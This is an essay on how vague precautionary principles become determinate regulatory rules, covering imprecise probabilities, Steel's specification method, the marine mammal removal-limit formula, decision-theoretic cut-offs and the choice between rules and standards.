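Someone knows in advance that they will be offered both bets, one immediately after the other. Accepting both guarantees a profit of $5, so refusing both is worse. In the version of the argument in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, the probability of H is anywhere from 10% to 80%. The expected value of bet A is then between −$5 and $12.50, and that of bet B is between −$7.50 and $10. If the person considers each bet separately, E-admissibility permits refusing both, and gamma-maximin requires it.

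Choosing freely among E-admissible options can be even worse. Suppose someone offers the other side of each bet, so that the first wins $10 if H is true and loses $15 if it is false, and the second wins $10 if H is false and loses $15 if it is true. Accepting each bet is best under some probabilities in the range, so E-admissibility permits accepting both, which guarantees a loss of $5. Gamma-maximin avoids this loss by refusing both bets, but it also refuses both in Elga's version and so misses the certain profit.

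Levi had already answered a similar worry of Walley's. He says that people who expect both choices should consider them together, and that people who don't expect the second have nothing to worry about when they make the first. Considering Elga's bets together solves the problem. Accepting only A, accepting only B and accepting both are each best for some probability of H, but refusing both is never best. E-admissibility therefore rules out refusing both, and gamma-maximin selects accepting both.

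A person who refuses bet A must still decide about bet B later. If only money matters, bet B is worth exactly as much to this person as to someone who was never offered bet A, so it may seem irrational to let the past refusal affect the decision. Bradley and Steele (2014) reply in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with inexact probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

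In practice, sticking to a plan seems reasonable enough. Someone who sees at the start that refusing both bets is a mistake can resolve not to do it, which gives them a good reason to accept bet B after refusing bet A. Regulators can do the same if they keep records and treat earlier decisions as relevant to later ones. This works less well when they can't foresee later decisions, as with Stefánsson's ten pesticides. But a regulator that unexpectedly misses a certain gain has had bad luck and hasn't chosen irrationally.

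### Have the reasons run out?

If Elga is right, the regulator in the release example should have one exact value for *p*, and would then almost always have one best option. But that option would be full release at 0.07, limited release at 0.08 and withholding at 0.12. A regulator with no evidence to distinguish these values could reach a determinate decision only by choosing one arbitrarily.

Levi distinguishes two reasons why someone might report a range. The person may be committed to an exact probability but unable to identify it. In that case, one of the three options is best by the regulator's own standards, but the regulator doesn't know which. Alternatively, the person may have concluded that the evidence doesn't support any exact probability. Levi says this can be a very clear judgement, because an exact figure would be "unwarranted and arbitrary" (1985, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia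 of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*). In that case, there is no hidden best option for the regulator to find. Epistemicists and supervaluationists disagree in a similar way about whether the word "serious" has a hidden boundary.

Critics find E-admissibility too permissive, and in the release example it permits all three options. Whether this is a fault depends on what the regulator left out of the model. Suppose most experts think that *p* is about 0.02 and only one thinks it could be 0.2. A plain range from 0.01 to 0.2 omits the fact that most experts favor the low figure, which is a reason for releasing the product. The permissive result would then be a failure of the model. But if the range reflects everything the regulator knows, selecting one option would require a reason that the evidence doesn't provide.

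More research might yield a single verdict. If it showed that *p* was at most 0.1, withholding would no longer be E-admissible. Research on *p* would not help with the rare bird, because the probability of losing it was already exact and people disagreed about the bird's value.

The regulator could also use precaution to choose among the remaining options, as Stewart proposes. Levi allows this but doesn't think rationality requires it. In his view, preferring the option with the best worst case expresses a further goal or value, not a judgment about how likely the harm is. A regulator who withholds the product for this reason can defend the decision as cautious, but can't say that the evidence required it. Another regulator with the same evidence and less concern for security could release the product without making a factual or logical mistake.

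## How is a vague principle turned into a working rule for one kind of case?

Regulators routinely reach definite decisions about chemicals and fishing nets, so someone must be supplying what the general precautionary principle leaves out. Steel describes in detail how to do this. He starts with what he calls the meta-precautionary principle, which bans using scientific doubt as an excuse for ignoring a serious threat. It limits which rules officials may use but doesn't select a policy.

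Officials then write a rule for one kind of case by filling in a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a remedy. Bioethicists call a similar process specification. Steel treats all three parts as adjustable. In one version, which Boyer-Kassem quotes, a scientifically plausible mechanism by which an activity could lead to catastrophe is enough to justify phasing out or significantly restricting that activity.

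The last part of the method is proportionality, the idea that more plausible or severe threats warrant more aggressive precautions. Steel thinks the usual statements of this idea are too vague to answer the charge that precaution forbids everything, so he defines proportionality by two requirements. Consistency means that a version of the principle can't justify a precaution that the same version recommends against. Efficiency means that officials should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

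Steel answers Sunstein's paralysis objection with a consistency requirement. Other defenders had relied on a de minimis threshold, under which very weak evidence never triggers the principle, but Steel points out that the side effects of a precaution can pass the threshold too. His test requires officials to apply the rule to its own remedy before adopting that remedy. One of his examples is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. If no version of the principle could consistently recommend a pre-emptive war there, the principle could not justify one. If thin evidence of a weapons programme were enough to trigger a version of the principle, thin evidence that the war would end in disaster would presumably trigger it too.

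### Choosing a safety target

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steel also proposes an order for specifying the principle's conditions. Officials first choose a safety target, and failure to meet it is the harm condition. They then choose the least demanding knowledge condition that still gives a consistent rule.

Some invented figures for the flame retardant can illustrate this. The rat study suggests that using it in sofas might permanently injure 100 children in a million. Fire statistics suggest that keeping it out of sofas would kill two children in a million. The regulator's target is for neither choice to kill or permanently injure more than 10 children in a million.

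The least demanding knowledge condition is that the harm is merely possible. This makes the rule inconsistent, because the retardant might breach the target, but so might the extra fires, since the statistics could be wrong. The regulator therefore tries a slightly stricter condition, that some scientific evidence indicates the harm. Now only the retardant triggers the rule, because the evidence indicates that deaths from fire would be well below the target. The regulator can justify keeping the chemical out of homes, either by refusing it or by approving it for aircraft seats only. The aircraft-seat licence sacrifices less, so the regulator chooses it on grounds of efficiency and reaches a determinate decision.

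It depends heavily on the target, though:

| Most children a choice may kill or injure | What breaches the target, on the evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | nothing | approve the retardant |
| 1 in 100,000 | the retardant | approve it for aircraft seats only |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | the retardant and the extra fires | the rule opposes its own remedy |

With the strictest target, the regulator has to raise the knowledge condition until only one of the two threats meets it. If the condition is evidence from humans, only the fires qualify, and the rule supports approving the retardant. The strictest target then leads to the same decision as the laxest. Steel could object that waiting for human evidence lets uncertainty delay action on the retardant, which the meta-principle forbids. But then the regulator has no acceptable rule at that target and must choose another target, and the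 procedure doesn't specify how.

Munthe's (2015) general objection, in *Precaution, Bioethics and Normative Justification*, is that officials can set the harm and knowledge conditions in innumerable ways, and that many of the resulting rules lead to proportionate but radically different precautions. The rules differ in what Munthe calls the "price of precaution", or how much people should give up for safety. He thinks Steel needs an ethical theory to settle how much that should be and has tried to do without one. He adds that inconsistency doesn't show that a version of the principle is bad. A version that always opposes its own remedies is merely useless in practice.

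Munthe is right about the target, but Steel's second step narrows the disagreement. Two careful officials who share a target and read the evidence the same way should usually reach much the same knowledge condition. They might still differ over how to rank the evidence, such as whether one small study of children is stronger than three good studies of rats.

People might also disagree about what counts as the harm. In his book, Steel argues that climate change could reasonably be called catastrophic because many millions of people could suffer severe harm. An effective carbon tax would lower world output by an estimated 1% to 3.5% by 2050, and he sees little basis for calling that an economic catastrophe. A rule against catastrophes therefore supports the tax without also opposing it. In a review of the book, Manson asks what makes something a health catastrophe or an economic one, and how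 to compare the two. Most people would probably agree with Steel here, but they might not agree about a tax that lowered output by 10%.

### Two other ways of filling in the blanks

The Encyclopedia also describes the economist Alan Randall's scheme, which has three variables, E, T and R. If there is evidence stronger than E of a threat more serious than T, officials should use a remedy more potent than R. Randall defines a threat as a chance of harm, so T combines how bad the harm would be with how likely it is.

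Randall wants remedies to produce knowledge as well as protection. Suppose the regulator allows the retardant in only 500 homes, whose owners agree to regular dust tests. The limit protects most children, and the tests show how much of the chemical escapes. Randall lets officials act on weaker evidence and against smaller threats when a remedy is more likely to produce knowledge, even if they doubt that it will work. Steel's efficiency requirement compares precautions only by cost, so Randall's scheme is better suited to cases where officials can learn while a remedy is in use.

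Randall's finished principle calls for measures beyond ordinary risk management when there is credible scientific evidence of a plausible threat of disproportionate harm. It still gives officials a direction in which to adjust the variables but no stopping point. "Credible", "plausible" and "disproportionate" all have borderline cases. Randall doesn't expect the principle to settle a decision alone, since he thinks officials must weigh it against other moral, political, economic and legal considerations.

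Hartzell-Nichols settles more in advance by limiting her principle to catastrophes. Her eight conditions define a catastrophe and specify how much officials must know before they act and which measures are appropriate. Under her procedure for applying these conditions, officials gather all the available information, assess how likely the harm is under different scenarios, list the possible precautions and how well each would work, and identify who is responsible for taking them. Two users who face an obvious catastrophe have a good chance of agreeing that her principle applies. But the principle doesn't settle what to do about a retardant that might lower some children's scores on a memory test by a few points.

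She thinks people should stop talking about "the" precautionary principle and write many narrow ones instead. Steel doubts this position is stable. Either the narrow principles have something substantial in common, in which case there is a general principle after all, or the word "precautionary" is empty, and so are the treaties that call for precaution. This is a fair worry about the treaties, but it matters less to an official who already has a clear rule for catastrophes and can apply it without knowing what other rules it resembles.

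### Dividing by 100

Toxicologists make precaution exact in a much simpler way, by dividing the acceptable dose in animals by an uncertainty factor, usually 100. If 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight is acceptable in rats, the acceptable dose for people is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram, so a 15-kilogram child could take in 7.5 milligrams.

The factor makes up for missing knowledge, especially about how well results in animals carry over to people. Toxicologists don't have to believe that harm begins just above 0.5. They are supposed to replace the default factor if they get better information. The method fits Steel's meta-principle well, because nobody has to wait for a study of children before setting a limit.

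Suppose researchers gave rats 5, 50 or 500 milligrams of a chemical, and only the highest dose slowed their learning. Any two toxicologists who start from 50, the highest dose that didn't, and divide by 100 will get the same limit for people, 0.5 milligrams. Their agreement depends on using the same factor, since dividing by 10 would give 5 and dividing by 1,000 would give 0.05. The limit also depends on which doses the researchers tested. The starting dose is 50 whether the harm begins at 60 or at 490, and if the middle dose had been 20, the limit would have been 0.2.

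The regulator assessing the flame retardant also needs to know how much of it children swallow in household dust. The calculation can then show whether they swallow too much, but not whether the remedy should be a warning label, a coating or a ban.

Steel wants precaution to govern how scientists assess evidence as well as how officials act on it. Manson also worries that this would count the same harm two or three times. For example, toxicologists might base a limit on the most sensitive species and divide it by 100, and a regulator might then allow only a tenth of that as an extra precaution. Each step may be reasonable, but nobody has decided that the total margin is the right one. One way to avoid this is to test all the steps together against a stated goal, as American scientists did for marine mammals.

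### The removal limit for marine mammals

In 1994 Congress amended the Marine Mammal Protection Act to require a "potential biological removal level" for every stock of marine mammals in American waters. A stock is a group of animals of one kind that live in the same area and interbreed. NOAA's *U.S. Marine Mammal Stock Assessments*, published in 1995 by the federal agency responsible for the oceans, quotes the definition. The level is the largest number of animals, apart from natural deaths, that people may remove while still allowing the stock to reach or maintain its "optimum sustainable population". Most of the removals at issue are accidental deaths in fishing gear. The statute also gives a formula:

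limit = minimum population estimate × half the maximum growth rate × recovery factor

With a minimum estimate of 1,000 whales, a maximum growth rate of 0.04 a year and a recovery factor of 0.5, the limit is 1,000 × (0.04 ÷ 2) × 0.5, or 10 whales a year. With a factor of 0.1 the limit is 2, and with a factor of 1.0 it is 20. Congress allowed any factor from 0.1 to 1.0, so two officials could have obeyed the statute and still set limits that differed tenfold. The statute was also loose about the minimum estimate, which only had to give "reasonable assurance" that the stock was at least that large.

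The biologist Paul Wade used computer simulations to choose both numbers. The agencies had interpreted an optimum population as one between the most the ecosystem can support (its carrying capacity) and the size at which the population adds the most animals each year. Wade (1994), in *Managing Populations Under the Marine Mammal Protection Act of 1994*, put the lower end of this range at about 60% of carrying capacity. He then set three standards:

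1. If the data have no serious faults and the recovery factor is 1.0, a population should have a 95% chance of being in the optimum range after 100 years. A population that starts at the bottom of the range should have a 95% chance of still being in it after 20 years.
2. A population of unknown status should meet the same standard even if the data are badly wrong.
3. Accidental deaths should delay the recovery of an endangered population by no more than 10%, again with 95% probability.

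Each simulated population had a carrying capacity of 10,000. Every four years the program simulated a survey by drawing a population estimate with random error, and it used the estimate to calculate the limit. It then removed about that many animals each year. Wade ran 1,000 simulations of 100 years for each of the eight combinations of reproductive rate (slow, like whales and dolphins, or fast, like seals), starting population (30% or 60% of carrying capacity) and survey quality (precise or imprecise).

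He repeated the trials with six kinds of faulty data. In one, fisheries killed twice as many animals as the records showed. In another, survey estimates were double the true number of animals, and in a third, surveys took place only every eight years.

Wade found that the program could meet the first standard by using the 20th percentile of the survey estimate as the minimum, which the true population has about an 80% chance of exceeding. With that minimum, recovery factors of 0.50 for seals and 0.65 for whales met or nearly met the second standard, and a factor of 0.15 met the third.

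Using a percentile makes the limit depend on how precise the population estimate is. Suppose a survey estimates that there are 1,000 whales, with a coefficient of variation (the error relative to the estimate) of 0.2. The 20th percentile is then 846, and with a recovery factor of 0.5 the limit is 8.5 whales a year. If the coefficient is 0.8, the 20th percentile is 553 and the limit is 5.5. A fishing industry that wants a higher limit therefore has a reason to support better surveys.

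Testing the whole formula also addresses Manson's worry about stacking precautions. In 1993 Barbara Taylor had tested the 2.5th percentile together with a factor of 0.5, and nearly all her simulated populations ended up well above the target. For the imprecise survey, using her percentile would have cut the limit from 5.5 whales to 2.5. Wade looked for less cautious numbers that would still meet the goal.

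More than one pair of numbers could pass the simulated tests. Wade notes that he could have put all the caution into the minimum estimate. Because some marine mammals might be most productive at 50% of carrying capacity instead of 60%, scientists then reran the trials with the lower figure and found that a factor of 0.5 was enough for both seals and whales. NOAA adopted 0.5 as the default for threatened and depleted stocks and for stocks of unknown status. For endangered species it chose 0.1 instead of 0.15, to allow for further unknown errors. This last step was a judgement, because nobody had run the faulty-data trials for recovery times.

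### What the formula settles

In its 1995 assessments, NOAA applied the factor of 0.1 to three stocks of large whales in the western North Atlantic. The other two columns show the limits that different factors would have given.

| Stock | Minimum estimate | Limit at 0.1 | Limit at 0.5 | Limit at 1.0 | Deaths a year caused by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right whale | 295 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
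| Sperm whale | 226 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Humpback whale | 4,848 | 9.7 | 48 | 97 | 1.0 |

(The right whale's maximum growth rate was 0.025, and the other two had the default of 0.04.)

Right whale deaths exceeded the limit at any factor up to about 0.7, and humpback deaths were within the limit at every factor Congress allowed, so officials who disagreed about the factor could still have agreed about these two stocks. The verdict on sperm whales was just as determinate, but it depended on NOAA's choice of factor for endangered species. Sperm whale deaths, at 1.6 a year, were more than three times the actual limit but would have been within the limit at a factor of 0.5.

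NOAA made another vague phrase exact in the same way. The act requires fisheries to reduce accidental deaths to "insignificant levels approaching zero", which Congress did not define. NOAA's working definition was less than 10% of the removal limit. For the humpbacks, 10% of the limit was 0.97 deaths a year. Fisheries were killing 1.0 a year according to the published figures, so they narrowly missed the target.

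Officials still have to use judgement when they apply the formula. The guidelines let them depart from the defaults if they explain why. For example, they might raise a factor of 0.5 to 0.75 if observers watched every boat in the fishery responsible for nearly all the deaths. Officials also decide which animals make up a stock. At a factor of 0.5, the limit for 2,000 dolphins is 20 if they are treated as one stock, but 10 per stock if they are split into two stocks of 1,000. A fishery that kills 15 dolphins from one of those smaller stocks would then be over the limit. NOAA recommends starting with the smallest groups that make biological and practical sense, which is the more cautious choice.

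The formula also needs data. Fisheries in the western North Atlantic were killing about 34 beaked whales a year, but NOAA had no minimum estimate for any of the species involved and could not calculate a limit. It classed them as "strategic" anyway, which required it to review them every year. The guidelines invoke the precautionary principle by name for a stock whose causes of death are completely unknown. Without advice from the scientific review groups, officials should treat such a stock as strategic until information shows otherwise. So the exact rule still includes a vague principle for cases it can't handle, but with a definite default.

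Even an exact limit doesn't determine the remedy. NOAA could conclude that too many right whales were dying without knowing which fishery should change its gear, or whether any should close.

### Criteria without a formula

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) takes a different approach. It covers threats to the environment and to human, animal and plant health, far too many kinds of case for one formula. Instead it gives officials criteria, which CORDIS's *Communication on precautionary principle now adopted*, a notice from the EU's research news service, lists. Precautionary measures should be:

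- proportional to the chosen level of protection
- non-discriminatory
- consistent with similar measures already taken
- based on an examination of the benefits and costs of acting and not acting
- open to review as new scientific data arrive
- capable of assigning responsibility for producing the evidence that a fuller risk assessment needs.

These criteria exclude some decisions. The Commission wanted them to prevent disguised protectionism, and a regulator could hardly ban an imported flame retardant while approving a domestic one with the same record. A permanent ban that no new study could reopen would also fail the criteria. But a temporary ban and a licence for use in aircraft seats might both meet all six. For instance, officials must examine costs and benefits, but the criterion doesn't specify how large the benefits must be.

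"The chosen level of protection" is what Steel calls the safety target, and the Commission leaves that choice to the decision-maker. The Commission's consistency criterion compares a measure with earlier measures, while Steel's compares a precaution with the rule that justifies it. The Commission's version could become more useful over time, because if officials have already restricted three retardants on the strength of a single rat study, they need a reason to treat the fourth differently.

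The Commission also doesn't set a general rule for who bears the burden of proof. According to the EU's official summary, a producer may have to prove that a product is safe when officials take precautionary action, but officials must consider this case by case and can't extend the requirement to all products.

Commenting on a proposal by Birch to extend precaution, the philosopher Colin Klein follows Steel in treating the principle as a norm about which norms to adopt. He thinks laws based directly on it are likely to be coarse in this way, less fine-grained than people would hope. The marine mammal limit is much finer, but only because Congress supplied a formula and a goal and NOAA's scientists supplied the percentages.

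### Who fixes the numbers

In both toxicology and marine conservation, the verdicts became determinate when someone with authority fixed the numbers. Science informed the choice. For example, Wade could use simulations to find which recovery factor gives a 95% chance of success, but not to establish that 95% was the right chance to aim for or that 100 years was the right period. To get a verdict, it was enough that NOAA made these choices and that the people who assess whales in Alaska and Florida used the same ones, whether or not the choices can be justified.

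People with authority can also change the numbers. Taylor, Wade and colleagues later proposed a finer scale of factors in *Recovery Factors for Endangered Marine Mammals*, because experience had shown that species classed as endangered face very different levels of risk. They offered the scale as a "straw man" for discussion at a workshop, where participants revised it.

A discussion draft from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) would go further by rewriting the statutory definition of the limit. *Panel to debate overhaul of marine mammal law* reports that the draft removes parts of the act that Republicans consider too close to the precautionary principle. In *House panel debates overhaul of marine mammal law*, Cusick (2025) reports that the draft's sponsor, Nick Begich of Alaska, told a July 2025 hearing that it was "a first step" and not a final product.

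Species Unite's *Demand That Congress Defend the Marine Mammal Protection Act* objects that the draft would lower the population target from "maximum productivity" to "continued survival". A lower target would let higher limits pass the same kind of simulation, so a number of deaths that is now too high could become acceptable without any change in the whales or in what scientists know about them. The draft also allows limits to be "designated as unknown", and one of its tests for exceeding the limit would not apply to a stock with that designation. For a stock like the beaked whales, where NOAA treated the lack of data as a reason for caution, the new rule could give an equally definite but opposite result.

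## Where should the cut-off lie, and does it matter if it is partly arbitrary?

Anyone who sets the numbers in a precautionary rule has to decide how probable a harm must be before officials act on it. They can work out this cut-off from how bad the possible mistakes would be, rather than guess.

Officials can make two mistakes. They can take a precaution against a harmless product, which costs F, or leave a harmful product alone, which costs M. (M counts only the damage that the precaution would have prevented, minus the precaution's own cost.) Let *p* be the probability that the product is harmful. Taking the precaution then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × F, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × M. Officials should take the precaution when doing nothing costs more:

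*p* × M > (1 − *p*) × F, which is the same as *p* > F/(F + M)

If F is 1 and M is 99, the cut-off is 1%. If M is 9, the cut-off is 10%. Officials don't need to know either cost in dollars, since the cut-off depends only on their ratio.

In this formula, being precautionary means setting M high. An official who thinks a missed harm is just as bad as a needless precaution has a cut-off of 50%. Someone who says "better safe than sorry" sets M well above F, but can accept the rest of the calculation.

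The formula is exact, but M may be as vague as the word "serious". Suppose a regulator can say only that approving a harmful flame retardant would be between 9 and 99 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. The cut-off is then between 1% and 10%. A 20% chance that the retardant is harmful is above every cut-off in that range, and a 0.5% chance is below all of them. At 4%, the verdict depends on which value of M the regulator uses.

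The cut-off also depends on the precaution. Kaivanto (2025) argues in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* that we must specify a precaution before we can say when it is justified, because each has its own F and M. Suppose banning the retardant has an F of 1 and an M of 99. A warning label costs a tenth as much but prevents less than a third of the harm, so its F is 0.1 and its M is 30. The cut-off for the label is about 0.3%, so a 0.5% chance of harm justifies the label but not the ban. A 1.2% chance justifies either, but the label has the larger expected net benefit, 0.26 against 0.20. The ban becomes the better choice at about 1.3%. Kaivanto therefore ends with a cost-benefit comparison of all the precautions whose cut-offs are met.

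Kaivanto also thinks it is a mistake to dismiss a risk just because its probability is below a fixed figure. If M is ten million times F, a one-in-a-million chance is well above the cut-off.

### Waiting for another study

Officials can often test a product before deciding what to do, just as doctors can test a patient who may have a disease before deciding whether to treat. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two cut-offs for the probability of disease. Doctors should withhold treatment below the lower cut-off, treat without testing above the higher one, and test first in between.

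A middle zone like this can make the exact cut-off much less important. Suppose F is 1, M is 9, and a test of the retardant costs 0.05. The test catches 90% of harmful products and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. Testing is then the best choice when *p* is between about 2% and 47%. Two regulators with cut-offs of 8% and 12% would disagree about a retardant with a 10% chance of being harmful if they had to decide at once, but given the option, both would test it. A bad result would raise the chance to 50% and a good one would lower it to about 1%, so they would agree after the test too.

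However, tests take time, and waiting for them can become the kind of delay that Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration is meant to prevent. Kaivanto uses signal detection theory, a statistical method for telling signals from noise, to work out when officials should stop waiting. An experiment gives each product a score, and harmful products tend to score higher. The score at which officials should restrict a product depends on the ratio (1 − *p*)F/*p*M. When the ratio is tiny, almost any score justifies a restriction, so officials may as well impose it now. Kaivanto calls this a red light. When the ratio is huge, almost no score would justify a restriction, and the product gets a green light. A ratio in between gives an amber light, which means "wait and monitor".

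The width of the amber zone depends on how well the experiment separates harmful products from harmless ones. The table uses Kaivanto's formula with F at 1 and M at 99. Waiting counts as pointless in the table if the experiment is at least 99% certain to support the same decision whether or not the product is harmful.

| Gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless products, in standard deviations | Permit now if *p* is below | Restrict now if *p* is above |
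|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.28% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 0.06% | 15% |
| 2 | 0.0013% | 89% |

If the experiment is useless and the gap is zero, both limits are 1%, the original cut-off. Kaivanto suggests this helps explain why debates polarise when people stop trusting scientists. Those people act as if no experiment could inform them, so the amber zone disappears and each group relies on its own view of the costs.

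In the last row, waiting is the best choice even when the product is 80% likely to be harmful, but the calculation omits any harm the product does while researchers study it. Waiting at that probability is sensible only if the product stays off the market in the meantime, so the amber zone needs a default rule on whether a product can be sold during the research. One compromise is a regulatory sandbox, in which a company tries out a product on a small scale, for a limited time, under supervision. Kaivanto thinks sandboxes suit particular uses of AI but not general-purpose models, because nobody can list all the uses of such a model or the costs of misjudging them.

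### Values that people refuse to trade

Since 2013 an industry group, the European Regulation and Innovation Forum, has promoted an "innovation principle", under which the European Union should fully assess how each new policy would affect innovation. Some critics see it as an attempt to neutralise the precautionary principle. Kaivanto argues that the weak forms of the two principles are compatible, because officials can use one formula to count both the full loss from missing a harm, as the precautionary principle requires, and the full loss from blocking a harmless product, as the innovation principle requires. This argument is right, but only because both principles have become reminders to do the cost-benefit analysis properly.

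The strong forms do conflict. They express what psychologists call protected values, which people refuse to trade for anything else. For example, someone might hold that no economic gain could justify the extinction of a single species.

This view violates the continuity condition of standard decision theory. If A is better than B and B is better than C, continuity requires that for some probability *q* between 0 and 1 (exclusive), a gamble that gives A with probability *q* and C otherwise is exactly as good as B for certain. Let A be a new harbour that does no damage, B no harbour, and C a harbour that wipes out a rare seahorse. Most people would reject the harbour if the chance of extinction were 50% and accept it if the chance were one in a billion. At some chance in between, they should find the two options equally good. Someone who treats the species as a protected value rejects the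 harbour at any chance of extinction above zero, so no such *q* exists.

For this person, M is infinite, so the cut-off is zero. Someone with an equally absolute commitment to innovation has an infinite F and a cut-off of 100%. A regulator who tried to respect both commitments would have to divide infinity by infinity, which has no definite value.

A common argument for continuity is that people accept tiny risks of terrible outcomes all the time. People who say that nothing is worth dying for still drive across town to see a film. This shows that they trade away some of their own safety, but not that they must do the same with a species. Kaivanto treats infinite costs as inconsistent with rational choice, but concedes that protected values give clear recommendations within each like-minded group, whereas opposing interest groups argue endlessly over F and M. But if leaving the harbour unbuilt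 might also endanger a species, a cut-off of zero rules out both building and not building, which is the paralysis Sunstein describes.

### Is a sharp line worth having?

Suppose regulators agree that any cut-off from 1% to 10% is defensible. They could publish a cut-off of 5%, although no one can show that 5% is better than 4% or 6%. Or they could tell officials to use their judgement and act when the risk is "unreasonable".

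A number would not remove all the vagueness. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule against vehicles in a park, which plainly excludes an ordinary car but may or may not exclude an electric toy car. Hart called this feature of general words "open texture" and thought lawmakers could not eliminate it because they cannot foresee every case or decide in advance what they would want in each. A regulator with a 5% cut-off for flame retardants may still have to decide whether a fire-resistant wool counts as one, but the number at least limits the argument to what the rule covers.

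The value of a fixed cut-off depends partly on how often officials will use it. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) calls a law a "rule" if its content is set before people act and a "standard" if its content is set afterwards, when someone judges what they did. Rules usually take more work to create, and standards take more work to interpret and apply. Suppose a rule takes 200 days to write and 2 days to apply to each product, while a standard takes 10 days to write and 40 to apply. The rule takes less time overall if there are more than five products. The case for a fixed cut-off is therefore stronger for flame retardants, of which there are dozens, than for a dying lake, which may be the only one of its kind.

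A fixed cut-off does not have to be crude. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) distinguishes when a law gets its content from how detailed it is. A regulator could announce in advance cut-offs of 1% for children's furniture and 10% for factory equipment.

Even a detailed rule will sometimes produce the wrong result. The legal theorist Frederick Schauer describes rules as entrenched generalisations, which people follow even where they fail. In a review of his book, the philosopher Judith Wagner DeCew illustrates the two ways they can fail. "Driving over 55 miles an hour is hazardous" is over-inclusive, because it is not true of every driver and road. A ban on drinking under the age of 21 is under-inclusive, because some older people cannot drink responsibly either. Schauer does not regard such a rule as defective, because officials who set it aside whenever it produced the wrong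 result would just be deciding each case on its merits. A legislature that wants a rule must think that officials would make worse mistakes without one.

Mistakes close to a precautionary cut-off usually add little expected loss. Suppose the loss from permitting a harmful product (M) is 19 times the loss from a needless precaution (F). The correct cut-off is then a 5% probability of harm, where acting and not acting have the same expected loss. If the regulator uses 6% instead, its worst mistake is to permit a product just below 6%, which adds an expected loss of about a fifth of F compared with restricting it.

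A fixed cut-off lets a company find out whether a 7% risk will be acceptable before it spends years on a product. Two regional offices can reach the same verdict without consulting each other. A fixed cut-off also helps officials resist pressure. If the standard is "unreasonable risk", a company with a risk of 5.1% can point out that officials accepted 5% last month, and the next company can ask for 5.2%. As with the series of slightly less harmful flame retardants, there is no obvious place to stop.

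The main disadvantage of a sharp cut-off is that companies have an incentive to manoeuvre around it. A company whose product has an estimated risk just above the cut-off, say 5.2%, has a strong reason to commission one more study, or to split the product into two applications with a risk of 2.6% each. Kaivanto mentions gaming by non-independent researchers as one reason experiments may distinguish poorly between harmful and harmless products. Companies also manoeuvre under vague standards, but there they try to influence the officials. A regulator can reduce the temptation by having independent laboratories do the tests and by using several small steps, such as a label at 0.3% and a ban at 1.3%, so that a company gains less by getting just under a cut-off.

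For a regulator that decides many similar cases, these advantages probably outweigh the mistakes. The argument is weaker for rare decisions with enormous stakes, where predictability matters less and a single mistake can outweigh all the rule's benefits.

### Fairness and the form of law

A precautionary rule also has to specify which evidence officials may act on. If there is no effect, scientists conventionally limit the chance that a study will find one to 5%, however serious the consequences of a mistake. One reason, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that false claims distort later research. Officials who wait for a finding that meets this standard may act too late. Kaivanto calls the precautionary principle a "patch" for this problem and thinks it would be unnecessary if scientists reported probabilities and officials weighed them together with the consequences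 of error.

In *The Politics of Certainty*, the philosopher Stephen John interprets the precautionary principle as a "social epistemic rule", meaning a rule about which claims a society should act on. He thinks policymakers should sometimes act on claims that scientists have not established, and that under any plausible conditions they would need guidance about when to do so, because of how scientists ought to weigh the risks of error. His disagreement with Kaivanto is smaller than it looks, since a world in which every scientist and official calculates perfectly is hardly plausible.

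John also thinks procedural fairness may require policymakers to be very reluctant to act on claims that are not scientifically established. If officials close a factory on a suspicion, for example, its owner might ask why they trusted that suspicion and ignored others. John suggests limiting precaution to significant environmental or public health disasters, where the stakes may justify the exception. A published cut-off would also help, because every factory would face the same test, although the owner could still dispute the estimate used to apply it.

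The legal philosopher Lon Fuller proposed eight tests of good law. Laws should be general, public, not retroactive, clear, free of contradiction, possible to obey and reasonably constant, and officials should follow them. A vague precautionary principle seems to fail several of these tests, but Ellis and FitzGerald (2004) argue in *The precautionary principle in international law* that the principle itself violates none of them, though many attempts to apply it do. They stress that it is a principle and not a rule, so officials may be right to apply it differently in different circumstances as long as they justify what they do.

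This defends the general principle by passing the problem on to the laws that apply it. A company subject to those laws still needs to know what they require. Ellis and FitzGerald address this difficulty most directly when they discuss constancy. Precaution calls for regular review, but if the rules keep changing, the equipment firms bought to comply may become worthless. One technique they mention is to require the "best available technology", which lets the wording stay the same as technology improves. The phrase can do this because it is vague, so it makes the law somewhat less clear.

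A numerical cut-off can do well on both tests. The regulator can keep it at 5% for decades, even as new studies change the estimate for each product and therefore the verdicts. None of Fuller's eight tests depends on whether 5% is better than 4%, so a partly arbitrary number can pass them all. A cut-off of zero is harder to defend, because no company can prove that its product carries no risk. Ellis and FitzGerald allow that legislators may set a condition nobody can meet if they think the activity should not go ahead without it, but the law then amounts to a ban.

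### An arbitrary point or an arbitrary range

Many countries let people vote at 18. It would be hard to prove that 18 is better than 17 or 19, but that doesn't make 40 equally defensible. Similarly, if the costs of error support any cut-off from 1% to 10%, a regulator has a reason to choose some point in that range, but no decisive reason to choose 5%. A regulator who chose 40% would have to believe that a missed harm is only one and a half times as bad as a needless precaution, which contradicts the judgement that produced the range.

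Taking the midpoint of the range still involves an arbitrary choice. The midpoint between 1% and 10% is 5.5%, but the midpoint between the two values of M, 9 and 99, is 54, which gives a cut-off of about 1.8%. Both methods treat the two ends of the range equally, yet they give opposite results for a product with a 3% risk, so someone has to pick a cut-off and publish it.

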